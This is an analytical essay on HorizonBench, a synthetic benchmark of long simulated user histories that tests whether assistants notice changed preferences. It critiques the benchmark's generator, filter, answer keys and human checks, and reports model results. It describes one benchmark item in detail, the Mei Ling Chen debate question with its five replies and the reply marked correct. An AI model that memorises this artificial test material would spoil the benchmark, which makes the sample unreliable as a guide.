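The preferences cover 30 domains. Each preference has attributes, each with a value. Chen's preference about emotional support, for example, has one attribute for the structure of a reply (at first "narrative storytelling") and another for its tone (at first serene and reflective). Other attributes record whether a user likes to carpool or, on a numerical scale, how much spontaneity they tolerate.

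Links run from one preference to others that depend on it. For instance, diet links to choice of restaurant, which links to plans for going out with friends. Each link is labeled with its type of dependence. These links help decide which preferences change together later, whereas the arrows in MemSim's network were used only to generate a profile at the start.

In the paper's notation, uₜ is the user's state at step t, and a life event changes it according to

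uₜ = f(uₜ₋₁, eₜ, G)

where eₜ is the event, G is the graph and f is the rule for updating the state, which in practice is a prompted language model. The assistant in the simulated conversations also has a state, aₜ, which contains its persona and the preferences it has learned so far.

### An occasion for each conversation

Each conversation needs an event that gives the user a reason to talk. The generator draws it from the distribution

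p(e | uₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, e₁, …, eₜ₋₁; β)

so the event depends on both states and on everything that has already happened, which prevents unrealistic repetition. The weights β set how often each kind of conversation occurs. Emotional support gets 26%, collaborative storytelling 26% and romantic interaction 22%.

The weights come from *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which analyzed chats that 244 people donated from Character.AI, a platform where users talk to invented characters. It reports emotional support in 80.33% of sessions, storytelling and impersonation in 77.87%, romantic roleplay in 68.03%, and three less common themes. The six figures total 304.5% because a session can have more than one theme. Dividing the first three by that total gives 26%, 26% and 22%, which is presumably how Li and colleagues got their weights.

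This calculation treats the six percentages as the frequency of each kind of conversation, but they are almost certainly shares of donors, since each matches a whole number of people out of 244 (196, 190, 166, 75, 60 and 56). Someone who tried romantic roleplay once would then count as much as someone who did little else. Character.AI's users may also differ from people who use a general assistant. The weights affect how typical the simulated conversations are, but not whether the recorded answers are right.

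### Events that change preferences

A life event changes two to five preferences at once with probability 0.15, a setting that Li and colleagues compare with a survey of 160 people. The paper uses the same index, t, for events and conversations. If the 0.15 applies at every step, a user with 159 conversations goes through about 24 such events in six months, or nearly one a week.

A change in one preference can spread through the graph's links to related preferences. If a health problem changes what someone eats, their restaurant choices and meal planning may change too.

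The published prompt for this step gives a language model the user's profile and a list of preferences that are "about to change due to a SINGLE significant life event". The model has to invent one realistic event connected to every preference on the list and give each preference at least one clearly different value, with a reason. The program saves the event as the provenance of the changes. As in AMemGym, the preferences to change are chosen before the event that explains them, although the formula suggests the opposite order.

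The generator then writes a short conversation in which the user refers to the event without stating any new values.

### From outline to text

For each conversation, a model first writes an outline that specifies which preferences come up, in what order and how openly. It then writes the messages one at a time:

user's message ~ p(m | uₜ, eₜ, conversation so far)

assistant's message ~ p(m | aₜ, user's message, conversation so far)

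The sign ~ means "drawn from". The user's messages depend on the user's true state, but the assistant's messages depend only on the information it has. The assistant gets a new persona to suit each occasion, such as a career counselor when the user changes jobs.

The outline prompt contains both the user's actual preferences and the ones the assistant has learned, so the model could easily have the assistant cater to a preference the user never expressed. The prompt therefore allows the assistant to rely only on preferences it knows from previous conversations or has heard earlier in the current one.

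Further instructions control how openly the user expresses a preference. In one mode, the user says things like "I strongly prefer X over Y". In another, the user drops hints that at most one or two readers in ten would notice. To study the effect of openness, Li and colleagues rewrote only the user messages that express preferences and the replies immediately after them, keeping the events, preferences and test questions the same.

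HorizonBench is an off-policy test, so a model that noticed Chen's campaign in November could not ask her whether she still liked stories.

### Tracking changes and expressions separately

For each preference, the generator records the events that changed it and the date the user last expressed it. A change does not reset that date. In an example from Li and colleagues, a user expresses a preference on day 10 and an event changes it on day 45. By then, the last expression is 35 days old.

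The generator uses the separate date when it creates test questions. By default, a preference is stale if the user last expressed it more than 30 days ago. A stale preference is eligible for *temporal recall*, a later conversation in which the assistant should act on the preference without a reminder.

| Day | What happens | Days since last expression |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | The user expresses the preference | 0 |
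| 41 | The preference becomes stale | 31 |
| 45 | A life event changes it, and the generator can test the new value at once | 35 |
| 76 | Earliest possible test if the change had reset the count | 66 |

The change doesn't reset the count, so the generator can test the preference while the user's latest statement is still the one from day 10. That statement is now wrong, and the only evidence of the change is the event on day 45. A reset would have given the user another month to mention the new value.

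When several preferences are stale, the generator picks one with probability proportional to the time since the user last expressed it. A preference last expressed 70 days ago is twice as likely to be picked as one last expressed 35 days ago. The generator can also give extra weight to preferences that have changed. It then has a model invent an occasion when the chosen preference would naturally matter.

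Questions about changed preferences are *evolved items*, and questions about unchanged ones are *static items*. Some evolved items have evidence of the new value besides the event. If the user expresses the new value on day 60, the count restarts and the preference becomes stale again on day 91, but the history then contains the correct answer. In a sample of 200 evolved items, 91 had a later conversation that expressed the new value. Those items resemble LongMemEval's updated facts more than the example with days 10 and 45.

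### Five replies to choose from

For the point of recall, the generator writes five replies in a similar tone: a correct one that suits the current value of the preference, and four wrong ones that suit other values of the same attribute. It picks some of those other values at random and has a model pick others for plausibility. If the preference has changed, one of the wrong replies, called the *pre-evolution distractor*, suits the user's original value.

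Choosing this distractor suggests that a model found the original preference but missed the change. Other wrong answers don't suggest this, although they may also match an outdated preference. For instance, Chen's preferred tone changed from serene to joyful in October, then to steady and confident in November. In December, the distractor uses the original value, serene, although a joyful reply would also be out of date.

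Human annotators found several faults in early versions of the items. Some replies were near-paraphrases of each other. Others did not fit the value they were supposed to express. In one item, three of the four replies suggested carpooling although they were meant for a user who didn't want to carpool. Some replies revealed the stored number, as in "your spontaneity tolerance is at 0.6". Li and colleagues revised the prompts to fix these problems before releasing the benchmark.

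### The history filter

A question tests memory only if a model needs the history to answer it. Li and colleagues therefore gave each candidate question to five models without the full history: GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. They kept only the questions that all five answered incorrectly, which left 4,245 of 45,006 candidates (9.4%).

If the models had guessed independently, all five would have failed on 33% of the items (0.8⁵). A pass rate of 9.4% would result if each model independently answered about 38% of the items correctly. The replies and the visible conversation must often have given away the answer, so some filter was necessary.

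According to their prompt, the five models saw some "intermediate" conversations and the current one up to the question, but not all of the earlier conversations in which the user might have expressed preferences. If the intermediate conversations included the one about the life event, the filter would have removed questions that a model could answer from the event alone, which are arguably the fairest questions about changed preferences.

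The filter removes an item if any of the five models picks the correct reply, so in the items that remain, some wrong reply usually looks more suitable. A model that ignored the history and chose whichever reply looked most suitable would probably score below the 20% expected from guessing.

Items with a wrong recorded answer are also more likely to pass, because the five models have no good way to arrive at that answer. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of the candidates had a wrong answer and that the models could only guess it. About a third of those candidates would pass, and they would make up 17% of the benchmark. This is why the released items need a separate check, which Li and colleagues carried out.

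### The size of the dataset

Three language models each generated 120 users, so that the results would not depend on one model's style.

| Generator | Conversations | Turns | Candidate items | Items kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17,048 | 434,233 | 13,217 | 1,052 | 8.0% |
| o3 | 20,239 | 600,889 | 19,108 | 981 | 5.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20,103 | 526,260 | 12,681 | 2,212 | 17.4% |
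| Total | 57,390 | 1,561,382 | 45,006 | 4,245 | 9.4% |

The 360 users have about 4,300 turns each, and a history averages about 163,000 tokens, roughly the length of a 400-page book. No items passed the filter for 14 of Claude's users, so the questions cover 346 users. Of the 4,245 items, 2,484 are evolved and 1,761 are static.

Gemini 3 Flash supplied slightly more than half of the items because its candidates passed the filter so often. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that its replies were harder to tell apart by quality alone. But the pass rate may also have been high because the replies expressed their intended values less clearly.

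### Mei Ling Chen's question

Chen's history is unusually long, at about 370,000 tokens over 75 episodes. The entries that matter for her December question are these:

| Date in 2025 | Event | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|
| September 26 | Conversation after a breakup | Structure: narrative storytelling; tone: serene and reflective |
| October | Restaurant fire and community rebuilding | Tone changes to joyful, pacing to action steps first |
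| November | National heritage award | Tone changes to steady and confident, encouragement to affirmations |
| November | Run for city council | Structure changes to a step-by-step action plan |
| December 4 | Eve of a live radio debate | Test question about structure |

The record lists only one change for the council run, although such events should change at least two preferences. It probably omits changes irrelevant to this question. The attributes also overlap. From October, Chen wants action steps first, but until November she also wants replies written as stories.

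By December 4, 69 days have passed since she asked for more stories. Unless she has expressed the preference again in the meantime, it is well past the 30-day limit. The debate is a natural occasion for encouragement, and Chen opens the conversation by asking for a "game plan". That is a slight hint that she wants steps, though she is asking how to prepare for the debate, not how she likes to be encouraged. Several turns later, she asks for the confidence jolt, and the tested model has to choose one of five replies:

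- A story about a lone advocate walking through Philadelphia at dawn. This is the pre-evolution distractor.
- A comparison between Chen and the cracked Liberty Bell, followed by a seven-second mantra to say on air. This is the correct answer.
- A series of questions for her to reflect on.
- Quick tips about her posture and her opening line.
- An invitation to breathe and recognize what she has already done.

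The correct reply is supposed to reflect a preference for step-by-step action plans, but it contains an image and a mantra and no sequence of steps. The quick tips look more like a plan, so a model could correctly infer what Chen now wants and still choose the wrong reply. The story is easy to match to its value because it opens with "Leaning into narrative storytelling". To answer correctly, a model must infer the new preference from the event and then use that preference to identify the reply. The second inference looks doubtful here even for a reader who knows the recorded value.

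### Stipulated and estimated causes

Li and colleagues describe Chen's life events as "causally grounded" and criticize earlier generators for lacking causal models of how preferences change. The causes in HorizonBench are stipulated, meaning that an evaluator writes into the simulation that a certain event changed a certain preference, although a language model fills in the details. To estimate such a cause instead, researchers would follow people who go through an event, compare them with similar people who don't, and measure the difference in what they want.

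The restaurant fire shows how much freedom the model has. The fire moved Chen's preferred tone from serene to joyful, apparently because the community came together to rebuild. If she had initially preferred a joyful tone, the model could have used the same fire to explain the opposite change. Both stories are plausible, and the generator has no data on real fires to help it choose between them.

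Even within the simulation, the event doesn't cause the change in the ordinary sense. We can test this by intervening, as with Pearl's sprinkler. Suppose someone prevented Chen from running for city council. Her preference for how replies are structured would still change, because it was already on the list of preferences to change when the model invented the campaign. The model would explain the change with some other event. The campaign may have influenced which new value she got, because the model writes the event and the values together.

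For the same reason, the dataset cannot show how often a particular event changes people. Suppose 150 of 1,000 simulated events change preferences, and the model chooses a new job as the explanation for 30 of them. Another 20 new jobs appear among the 850 events that don't change preferences. New jobs would then appear to change preferences in 30 of 50 cases, or 60%. If the model had chosen a new job as the explanation twice as often, the figure would be 60 of 80, or 75%, even though users' responses to new jobs were the same.

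Language models are trained on a great deal of text about how people react to events, so their choices probably contain some information about real people. Giving the model the event first and asking what changes would make better use of that information, but it still might not isolate the effect of the event. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) used models to simulate demand for products and compared the results with a real experiment on 40 of them. Varying one detail in the prompt also changed how the models filled in details that the prompt left out, and the results were sometimes implausible. A model told that Chen is running for office might likewise fill in that Chen has less free time and gets more public attention, and those details would also affect its answer.

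Filling in the missing details is an imperfect fix. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that specifying competitors' prices, for example, makes them artificially prominent in the simulated decision. Gui and Toubia instead told the models how the experiment was designed, which improved the results for every model they tested.

*Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) defends such experiments, arguing that the comparison is still randomized if researchers assign the prompts at random, and that human subjects also fill in missing details. For example, someone who sees a job applicant ask for more money may assume that the job usually pays more. On this view, the experiment can identify a cause, but the result may not apply in other settings. This defense is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to HorizonBench, whose generator never assigns events at random to compare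 users with and without them.

Stipulated causes are still useful for testing assistants. Because Li and colleagues know which conversation contains the event, they can add a sentence to it, leave everything else alone and see whether a model's answer changes. This is an experiment on the assistant, so it can show that a model overlooks the campaign, but not that people who enter politics stop wanting stories. Training an assistant on these histories would teach it the generator's assumptions about how life events change people, perhaps including that such changes happen almost every week.

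## Whether HorizonBench's recorded answers can be recovered from the text

HorizonBench's recorded answers are true of its simulated users by definition, but they may not be fair answers for a model that has only the text. Li and colleagues give two conditions for fairness. The new value must follow from the life event, and the option marked correct must be the one that expresses that value. For example, Mei Ling Chen's run for city council should imply that she now wants action plans, and the correct reply should be recognizable as an action plan.

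An answer key can be unfair even when the record behind it is accurate. Suresh (2026), in *When the Label Ignores the Request*, examined a benchmark in which one language model plays a listener and another recommends music. The official answer at each turn is the track the recommender played next, which the log records correctly. Suresh found 82 turns in which the listener asked for a particular song, and in 41 of them the official answer was a different song. For example, one listener asked for "Mothership Connection (Star Child)" by Parliament, but the official answer was "Intimate Connection" by Kleeer. The recommender had to choose from a small pool of tracks without repeating any, so it often couldn't play the song the listener wanted.

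Spencer (2026), in *Ground Truth First*, checks that each question can be answered from the text before using it. Like HorizonBench's, Spencer's generator writes the facts about a user first and the chats and emails afterwards. A model then reads everything written for that user and tries to answer each question. It answered 215 of 220 correctly. Spencer dropped the other five, where the only evidence came from someone else's email, which the model did not treat as fact.

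HorizonBench's filter removes questions that models can answer without the full history, but it doesn't remove questions that nobody could answer even with that history. Adding Spencer's check would not solve this, because when a model fails a question about Chen, the text might not support the answer or the model might have overlooked the campaign. Dropping every question that models fail would also remove the failures that HorizonBench is supposed to find. The check needs people, or at least a reader who is given the relevant evidence directly.

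### The April and November versions

Li and colleagues published the HorizonBench paper in April 2026 and revised it on November 19. The two versions treat human checks very differently.

| | April 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chen's "step-by-step action plan" option | A Liberty Bell comparison and a seven-second mantra | An explicit three-step plan |
| Early annotation rounds | Validation of the benchmark | Work on earlier versions of the generator |
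| Can people infer the new value? | Not tested separately | 60 items, three annotators each |
| Does each reply express its value? | Not tested separately | 5,000 replies, two models |
| Best model's accuracy | 52.8% | 52.8% |

In the April version, three annotators answered each of about 900 items after reviewing the user's profile and history. Their majority vote matched the recorded answer on 63.7% of the items in one round and 56.4% in the next. Li and colleagues took this as confirmation that the benchmark tests whether models update their beliefs. But the majority vote also failed to match the recorded answer on roughly four items in ten. The annotators may have missed something in a very long history, or the answer may not have been there, and these percentages are consistent with either explanation.

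Li and colleagues also reported that at least one of the three annotators chose the recorded answer on 81% of the items in the second round. If three people guessed at random among five options, at least one would choose it on 49% of items, so the 81% is less impressive than it sounds.

The annotators often disagreed with each other too. Li and colleagues measured this with Fleiss' kappa, which works like Cohen's kappa but allows more than two annotators:

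κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of annotator pairs that agree, averaged over the items, and Pₑ is the share that would agree by chance. With three annotators, an item counts as 1 if all of them agree, 1/3 if only two do and 0 if all three differ. Kappa was 0.51 in the first round and 0.37 in the second. If chance agreement was 20%, as it would be if annotators used all five options equally often, about 61% of pairs agreed in the first round and 50% in the second.

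An appendix to the April version already described these rounds as part of developing the generator. The November version says explicitly that the rounds used earlier generators, and it lists the three defects that Li and colleagues fixed before release (near-paraphrases, mismatched replies and quoted numbers). Li and colleagues also no longer consider human accuracy on full items a meaningful reference, because each question comes with a book-length history.

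The April version described another source of disagreement besides the three defects. Some attributes, such as how positive a reply should be, fit several replies. When the recorded value was "positive", annotators split between a warm anecdote and practical encouragement. Li and colleagues regarded this as natural subjectivity rather than a generation error, but it is still a problem because the answer key marks one of the two replies wrong.

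Chen's example changed as well. The three-step plan in the November version is recognizable as a plan, unlike the Liberty Bell reply. All 25 models have the same overall scores in both versions, but a single item can change a score by only 0.02 percentage points, so the scores do not show which wording the models saw. It is also unclear from one revised example whether other items changed.

### What the realism ratings measure

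The largest human check in the November version covers 4,235 of the 4,245 released items. Three annotators judged whether each item suited the situation, whether the conversation flowed realistically and whether the assistant's persona was consistent. They answered yes 99.7%, 99.7% and 99.4% of the time, and the majority said yes to all three questions on every item.

None of these questions requires annotators to identify the correct reply. If someone changed Chen's answer key to make the story the correct reply, the annotators would still see the same conversation and the same five replies, so they would have no reason to change their ratings. A good wrong answer is also supposed to suit the situation, so one would expect high ratings whether or not the key is right.

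The ratings are also too uniform to separate good items from bad ones. MemSim had a similar problem, with near-perfect naturalness scores for messages that read rather oddly. It might have been better to have the annotators choose an answer instead of rating the items, at least where someone could first pick out the few relevant conversations.

### Inferring the new value

Li and colleagues had three annotators answer 60 items about changed preferences, 20 from each of the three generators. The annotators saw the user's profile, the preference and attribute in question, the earlier value and the user's messages from the conversation about the life event. They then chose which of the item's five values described the user after the event.

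| Measure | Share matching the recorded value |
|---|---|
| Average for a single annotator | 85.0% |
| Majority of the three | 86.7% |
| All three annotators | 70.0% |
| Majority, where the event is the only evidence (36 items) | 83.3% |
| Majority, where the user later expresses the new value (24 items) | 91.7% |

This is good evidence that the generator's changes are not arbitrary. People who read about the event usually named the same new value as the model that generated it, although guessing would have matched only 20% of the time. The 36 items where the event is the only evidence are the most important, because the rest of the history can't correct a bad inference there. The majority was right on 30 of them, but with so few items, the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from 68% to 92%.

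The higher figure for the other 24 items probably means little, because the annotators saw only the conversation about the event and could not have used a later statement of the new value.

Li and colleagues report a kappa of 0.79 for this study. The percentages in the table imply that between 76% and 81% of pairs agreed, which would give a kappa of 0.69 to 0.76 if chance agreement was 20%, though they may have estimated chance agreement differently. Agreement was high either way and much higher than in the early rounds, but the task had also become much easier, so the comparison doesn't show how much the repairs to the generator helped. Kappa also measures only whether annotators agree, so it would rise even if all three made the same mistake.

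A more serious limitation is that every item in the study involved a preference that had changed. Annotators who saw an earlier value and a major life event could easily assume that the value was now different, and they would always be right. They mostly had to work out the new value, while a model reading Chen's history also has to decide whether the value changed.

In the invented probabilities at the start, the reader gave Chen a 60% chance of wanting stories throughout. If the reader rules that out, only action plans remain, and the answer becomes obvious. Repeating the study with some unchanged preferences mixed in would show how often people see a change that the generator did not make.

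### Recognizing the reply

Li and colleagues tested whether the replies express their recorded values by having two models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, classify the replies from 1,000 items. Each model read one reply at a time, with the attribute's name and its five possible values but without the history or the other replies, and chose the value the reply reflected. GPT-6 Astra chose the recorded value for 81.6% of the 5,000 replies, and Gemini 4 Argon for 82.0%.

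These figures combine correct and incorrect replies, which may differ in how easy they are to recognize. Under the published prompt for writing the alternatives, each one should "naturally reference" its value. This instruction does not apply to the correct reply, which is already in the conversation. The story and the mantra in Chen's April question fit this pattern.

Four out of five replies are alternatives, so the overall rate mostly reflects how often the models recognized those. An overall rate of 82% could mean that they recognized 85% of the alternatives and only about 69% of the correct replies, or 80% of the alternatives and 89% of the correct replies. Publishing the two rates separately would show how often the models recognized the correct replies.

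Another experiment by Li and colleagues gives some reason to expect the lower end. They added a sentence to 200 items that stated the user's new value outright, and Gemini 4 Argon still chose the correct reply only 69.0% of the time. Some of those errors may come from the model itself, since PrefEval showed that models don't always apply a preference they know about.

### A rough estimate for both conditions

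Li and colleagues do not combine their two checks. Multiplying the rates gives a rough estimate of how many items about changed preferences meet both conditions:

0.867 × 0.818 ≈ 0.71

By this estimate, about 71% of these items have an answer that follows from the event and appears in a recognizable reply. The estimate is 68% when it uses only the items where the event is the sole evidence.

The calculation uses the majority vote of three annotators to decide whether a value follows from the event, and assumes that the two samples represent the same kind of item. It also assumes that correct replies are as recognizable as the alternatives, which is doubtful. Multiplying the rates assumes that an item with a surprising value is no more likely than others to have an unclear reply. This last assumption matters less, because the result would be between 68% and 82% however the two problems were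 related.

The estimate may be too high because it ignores wrong replies that seem to express the right value. If a model that misreads a reply is equally likely to name any of the other four values, about 17% of the items would contain at least one such reply, and excluding them would lower the estimate to about 59%. The estimate may also be too low, because a model taking the test sees all five replies together, and a reply that is unclear by itself may be easy to identify when the other four are clearly worse.

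A reader who correctly answered the estimated 71% of items whose answers can be recovered from the text, and guessed on the rest, would score about 77%. The 71% is therefore not a ceiling on scores, and the best model's 52.8% leaves plenty of room for improvement. The estimate excludes the 1,761 static items, where the user has expressed the current value and nobody has to infer it from an event.

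### How the filter collects doubtful answers

If the estimate is roughly right, 29% of the items about changed preferences have a doubtful recorded answer. The generator may make mistakes less often than that, because items with a wrong recorded answer pass the filter more often than others.

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this effect in ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs for testing image classifiers. People had already relabeled its 50,000 validation images, so Guo could count the errors that a filter lets through. About 11% of all the original labels were wrong. Among the images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong, the figure was 61%. The relation is

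share of survivors with wrong labels = π × c / f

where π is the share of wrong labels before filtering, c is the share of wrongly labeled items that survive and f is the share of all items that survive.

In HorizonBench, f is 9.4%. If the five filter models could only guess on items with doubtful answers, c would be about 33%. A final share of 29% would then require doubtful answers in only about 8% of the original candidates. Both checks by Li and colleagues used released items, so the 71% estimate already includes this effect.

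Guo's 61% figure does not apply to HorizonBench, where models choose among only five replies. Guo's classifiers chose among 1,000 labels, and the effect was much weaker when Guo restricted them to 200, as in the filter for another benchmark, ImageNet-A. ImageNet-A also suggests human review as a remedy. People selected clear images after the filtering, and a human audit found wrong labels on 10% of the released images, no more than in ImageNet as a whole. Two models that judged the same benchmark found wrong labels on only 4% and missed most of the errors, which is a reason to have people repeat HorizonBench's check of the replies.

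Doubtful recorded values do not seem to explain most of the models' difficulty. On the 42 items where all three annotators chose the recorded value, the 25 models averaged 29.9%, compared with 25.1% on all items about changed preferences. But the annotators agreed only about what the user now wanted, so some of the remaining errors may come from replies that do not clearly express that preference.

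## What HorizonBench found about models and changed preferences

Li and colleagues tested 25 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on HorizonBench's 4,245 questions. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 52.8% correct, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet (47.8%) and Claude Opus 4 (45.1%). The average was 26.3%, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. Each model received the user's whole history, with the earliest turns removed if the history was too long to process.

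The April version of the paper attributes these results mainly to *belief-update failure*, in which a model answers from a preference the user no longer holds even though the history contains evidence of the change. A model with this problem would tell Mei Ling Chen a story on the eve of her debate. The later experiments confirm that models do this, but this failure seems to explain fewer of their errors than the April version suggests.

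### Why ten models scored below the guess rate

A model that does worse than random guessing must be favoring wrong replies. Eight of the ten models scored below 20% even on questions about unchanged preferences. GPT-5, for example, got 15.4% of these right, compared with 12.2% of the questions about changed preferences. In April, Li and colleagues explained the low scores by saying that models choose the outdated reply, but this doesn't explain the low scores on questions about unchanged preferences, which have no outdated reply.

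The history filter is a better explanation, because it mostly left questions in which a wrong reply looks more suitable than the correct one. GPT-5 scored 13.5% overall, but it may still have learned something from the history, because it might have scored even lower without it.

Four of the five models used to filter the questions were also among the 25 tested: GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The filter removed every question that any of the five could answer without the full history, which put these four at a disadvantage. They averaged 20.9%, compared with 27.3% for the other 21. Models that tend to find the same replies appealing as the filter models do may share some of this disadvantage, so the ranking is a poor guide to which model understands users best.

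The ranking also depends on which model generated the users. Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked second with 55.1% on users generated by o3, but fourteenth with 23.3% on users generated by Gemini 3 Flash.

### Two measures of belief-update failure

The evolved–static gap is a model's accuracy on changed preferences minus its accuracy on unchanged ones. It averaged −2.7 percentage points across the 25 models and was negative for every one, ranging from −1.1 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to −6.9 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models' results are not independent, because every model answered the same questions about the same users. Li and colleagues accounted for this by repeatedly resampling the users, which gave a 95% interval of −4.2 to −1.1 for the average gap.

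Changed preferences are therefore only slightly harder. The average model also failed on 72% of the static items, where the user's preference had not changed since they expressed it. Most of the benchmark's difficulty must come from something other than changed preferences, although the April version calls state tracking the "primary bottleneck". The recorded answers are also more doubtful for evolved items, which could explain some or all of the small gap.

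The other measure is how often models chose the outdated reply when they got an evolved item wrong. Each item has four wrong replies, so the share would be 25% if errors were spread evenly. The average was 29.2%, with an interval of 26.9% to 31.4%. The average model got about 75% of evolved items wrong, so it chose the outdated reply on roughly 22% of all evolved items, compared with 19% if its errors had been spread evenly.

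The two measures behave very differently across the three generators:

| Model that generated the users | Errors choosing the outdated reply | Evolved–static gap (points) | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 38.2% | −2.9 | 981 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.7% | −2.8 | 1,052 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.6% | −2.5 | 2,212 |

The gap is about the same for all three, but models' tendency to choose the outdated reply over other wrong replies comes almost entirely from o3's users, who supply less than a quarter of the items. The April version reports that models chose the outdated value in over a third of their errors, which fits o3's users but not the benchmark as a whole. When models were wrong about the other users, they were no more likely to choose the outdated reply than another wrong one, but this doesn't mean they kept track of those users' changed preferences.

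Even for o3's users, 25% may be the wrong baseline. The original value may suit the user's profile better than the other wrong values, so a model could choose it without finding the conversation where the user expressed it. A better baseline would be how often models choose the outdated reply when they can't see the history.

Li and colleagues also checked whether models follow the value that appears most often in the history. The new value appeared more often than the old one in about two-thirds of the evolved items. If models followed the more frequent value, their accuracy would be higher in these items. With o3's users it was lower, averaging 20.8%, compared with 34.4% when the old value was more frequent. The pattern was similar for Claude's users and slightly reversed for Gemini's.

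### Shorter histories, different wording and a weaker filter

To test other explanations, Li and colleagues varied the length of the history, the wording of the preferences and the strictness of the filter. The table gives averages for the 25 models, with o3's 981 items as the baseline.

| Version | Static items | Evolved items | Gap (points) | Errors choosing the outdated reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
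| Baseline | 28.9% | 26.0% | −2.9 | 38.2% |
| Shorter history | 31.4% | 25.7% | −5.7 | 47.7% |
| Preferences stated explicitly | 29.0% | 27.2% | −1.8 | 49.7% |
| Preferences only hinted at | 28.6% | 25.0% | −3.6 | 58.8% |
| Weaker filter | 40.3% | 37.9% | −2.5 | 54.3% |

In the shorter version, the test came within 14 days of when the user last expressed the preference, and the input was about 95,000 tokens long. Accuracy rose on static items but stayed about the same on evolved ones. It should have risen on both if models failed only because they lost track of things in long texts, so length is probably not the whole problem. But this version uses a different set of questions, and only 233 of them concern changed preferences.

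Wording made little difference to overall accuracy, which was 27.9% with explicit statements and 26.4% with hints. It had a larger effect on which wrong replies models chose. Li and colleagues suggest that models fall back on earlier values when the cues are weak, which would explain why hints led to more outdated answers than explicit statements did. This doesn't explain why explicit statements also led to more outdated answers than the original wording did. Perhaps a clearly stated old preference is easier to find, so models choose it more often.

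The weaker filter kept a question if at least three of the five filter models failed on it, rather than requiring all five to fail. Average accuracy rose from 27.0% to 38.9%, and Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 53.2% to 73.7%. The headline scores therefore depend heavily on the filter threshold, which is unrelated to the users or their preferences.

Errors also shifted toward the outdated reply. The strict filter favors questions with a very appealing wrong reply, which often isn't the outdated one and so may draw errors away from the outdated one. If so, the benchmark's average of 29.2% understates how often models hold on to old preferences. However, the rewritten conversations all belong to o3's users, and the weaker-filter items apparently do too. Errors on those users' questions already favored the outdated reply most, so the same experiments on the other generators' users would be more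 informative.

### Telling the model what changed

The November version adds a more direct test. Li and colleagues took 200 items about changed preferences, drawn from all three generators, and gave them to two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model answered every item with three different inputs:

- The full history.
- Only the relevant conversations: those expressing the old value, the one about the life event, and any later ones expressing the new value.
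- The same conversations, with one sentence added to the user's side of the event conversation that says the preference has changed and gives the new value.

In Chen's case, the added sentence would say that since announcing her run for city council, she wants step-by-step action plans.

| Input | Median length (tokens) | GPT-6 Astra: correct | GPT-6 Astra: outdated reply | Gemini 4 Argon: correct | Gemini 4 Argon: outdated reply |
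|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 117,000 | 28.5% | 29.5% | 63.5% | 19.5% |
| Relevant conversations, change implied | 5,300 | 27.0% | 38.0% | 58.0% | 23.5% |
| Relevant conversations, change stated | 5,300 | 49.0% | 24.5% | 69.0% | 17.0% |

Removing more than 95% of the text, which left little besides the right conversations, didn't help GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Argon, so their main problem can't have been finding those conversations. Adding a single sentence then raised GPT-6 Astra's accuracy by 22 points (95% interval 14.5 to 29.5) and Gemini 4 Argon's by 11 (3 to 19).

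The sentence might have helped for another reason, such as sharing words with the correct reply. To check, Li and colleagues tried a paraphrase that avoided the value's own words, on the 195 items where they could write one. They also tried an irrelevant sentence about the user clearing out their email inbox after the event. For GPT-6 Astra, the paraphrase added 16.9 points and the irrelevant sentence made almost no difference, so the information in the sentence must have mattered. The result for Gemini 4 Argon is less clear, because the paraphrase added 6.7 points and the irrelevant sentence added 4.6. The irrelevant sentence also mentions the event, which may have drawn the model's attention to it.

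Adding a sentence that said the preference had changed and gave its new value removed 30% of GPT-6 Astra's errors and 26% of Gemini 4 Argon's. These are probably the best available estimates of how much belief-update failure matters on HorizonBench for these two models, but they combine cases where a model overlooked the change with cases where it noticed the change but inferred the wrong value. A sentence saying only that the preference had changed would show how often each mistake occurred.

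GPT-6 Astra gained more on the 109 items where the event was the only evidence of the change. Its accuracy rose from 20.2% to 46.8%, while Gemini 4 Argon's rose from 51.4% to 63.3%. Accuracy also rose for Gemini 3 Flash's users, by 24 points for GPT-6 Astra and 16 for Gemini 4 Argon. The 25 older models had shown no extra tendency to choose the outdated reply for those users, so counting outdated replies may miss many failures to take in a change.

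#### The errors that remained

GPT-6 Astra still got 51% of the items wrong after the user had stated the new preference. Some correct replies don't clearly express the intended value, but Gemini 4 Argon answered 69% of the same items correctly, so unclear replies can't explain all of GPT-6 Astra's errors. Doubtful recorded values can't explain them all either, because GPT-6 Astra also made many errors on the 42 items where all three human annotators had inferred the recorded value. It scored 33.3% on those items with the full history and 57.1% with the change stated, while Gemini 4 Argon scored 76.2% and 83.3%.

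Both models sometimes kept to the old preference after the user had replaced it. Even when an added sentence stated the change, each chose the outdated reply about twice as often as it would have if its errors had been spread evenly across the wrong replies. GPT-6 Astra had chosen the outdated reply on 76 items when the change was only implied, and the added sentence corrected 33 of them. For Gemini 4 Argon, it corrected 27 of 47. As with GPT-4o in PrefEval, the models didn't always apply a preference that was in the text.

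### Notes and retrieval

An assistant that serves someone for months usually can't reread every conversation, so it keeps notes or searches its records. Li and colleagues tested note-taking on the same 200 items. Each model read the relevant past conversations and wrote up to 400 words of notes about the user, with instructions to record any preference that had changed and why. It then answered using only its notes and the final conversation.

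Accuracy fell from 27.0% to 21.5% for GPT-6 Astra and from 58.0% to 42.0% for Gemini 4 Argon. Gemini 4 Argon also chose the outdated reply more often (31.5%, up from 23.5%). The models wrote their notes before seeing the question. If a model missed the significance of Chen's campaign at that stage, it might have recorded her love of stories as current and left the campaign out. It would then have had no chance to correct the mistake.

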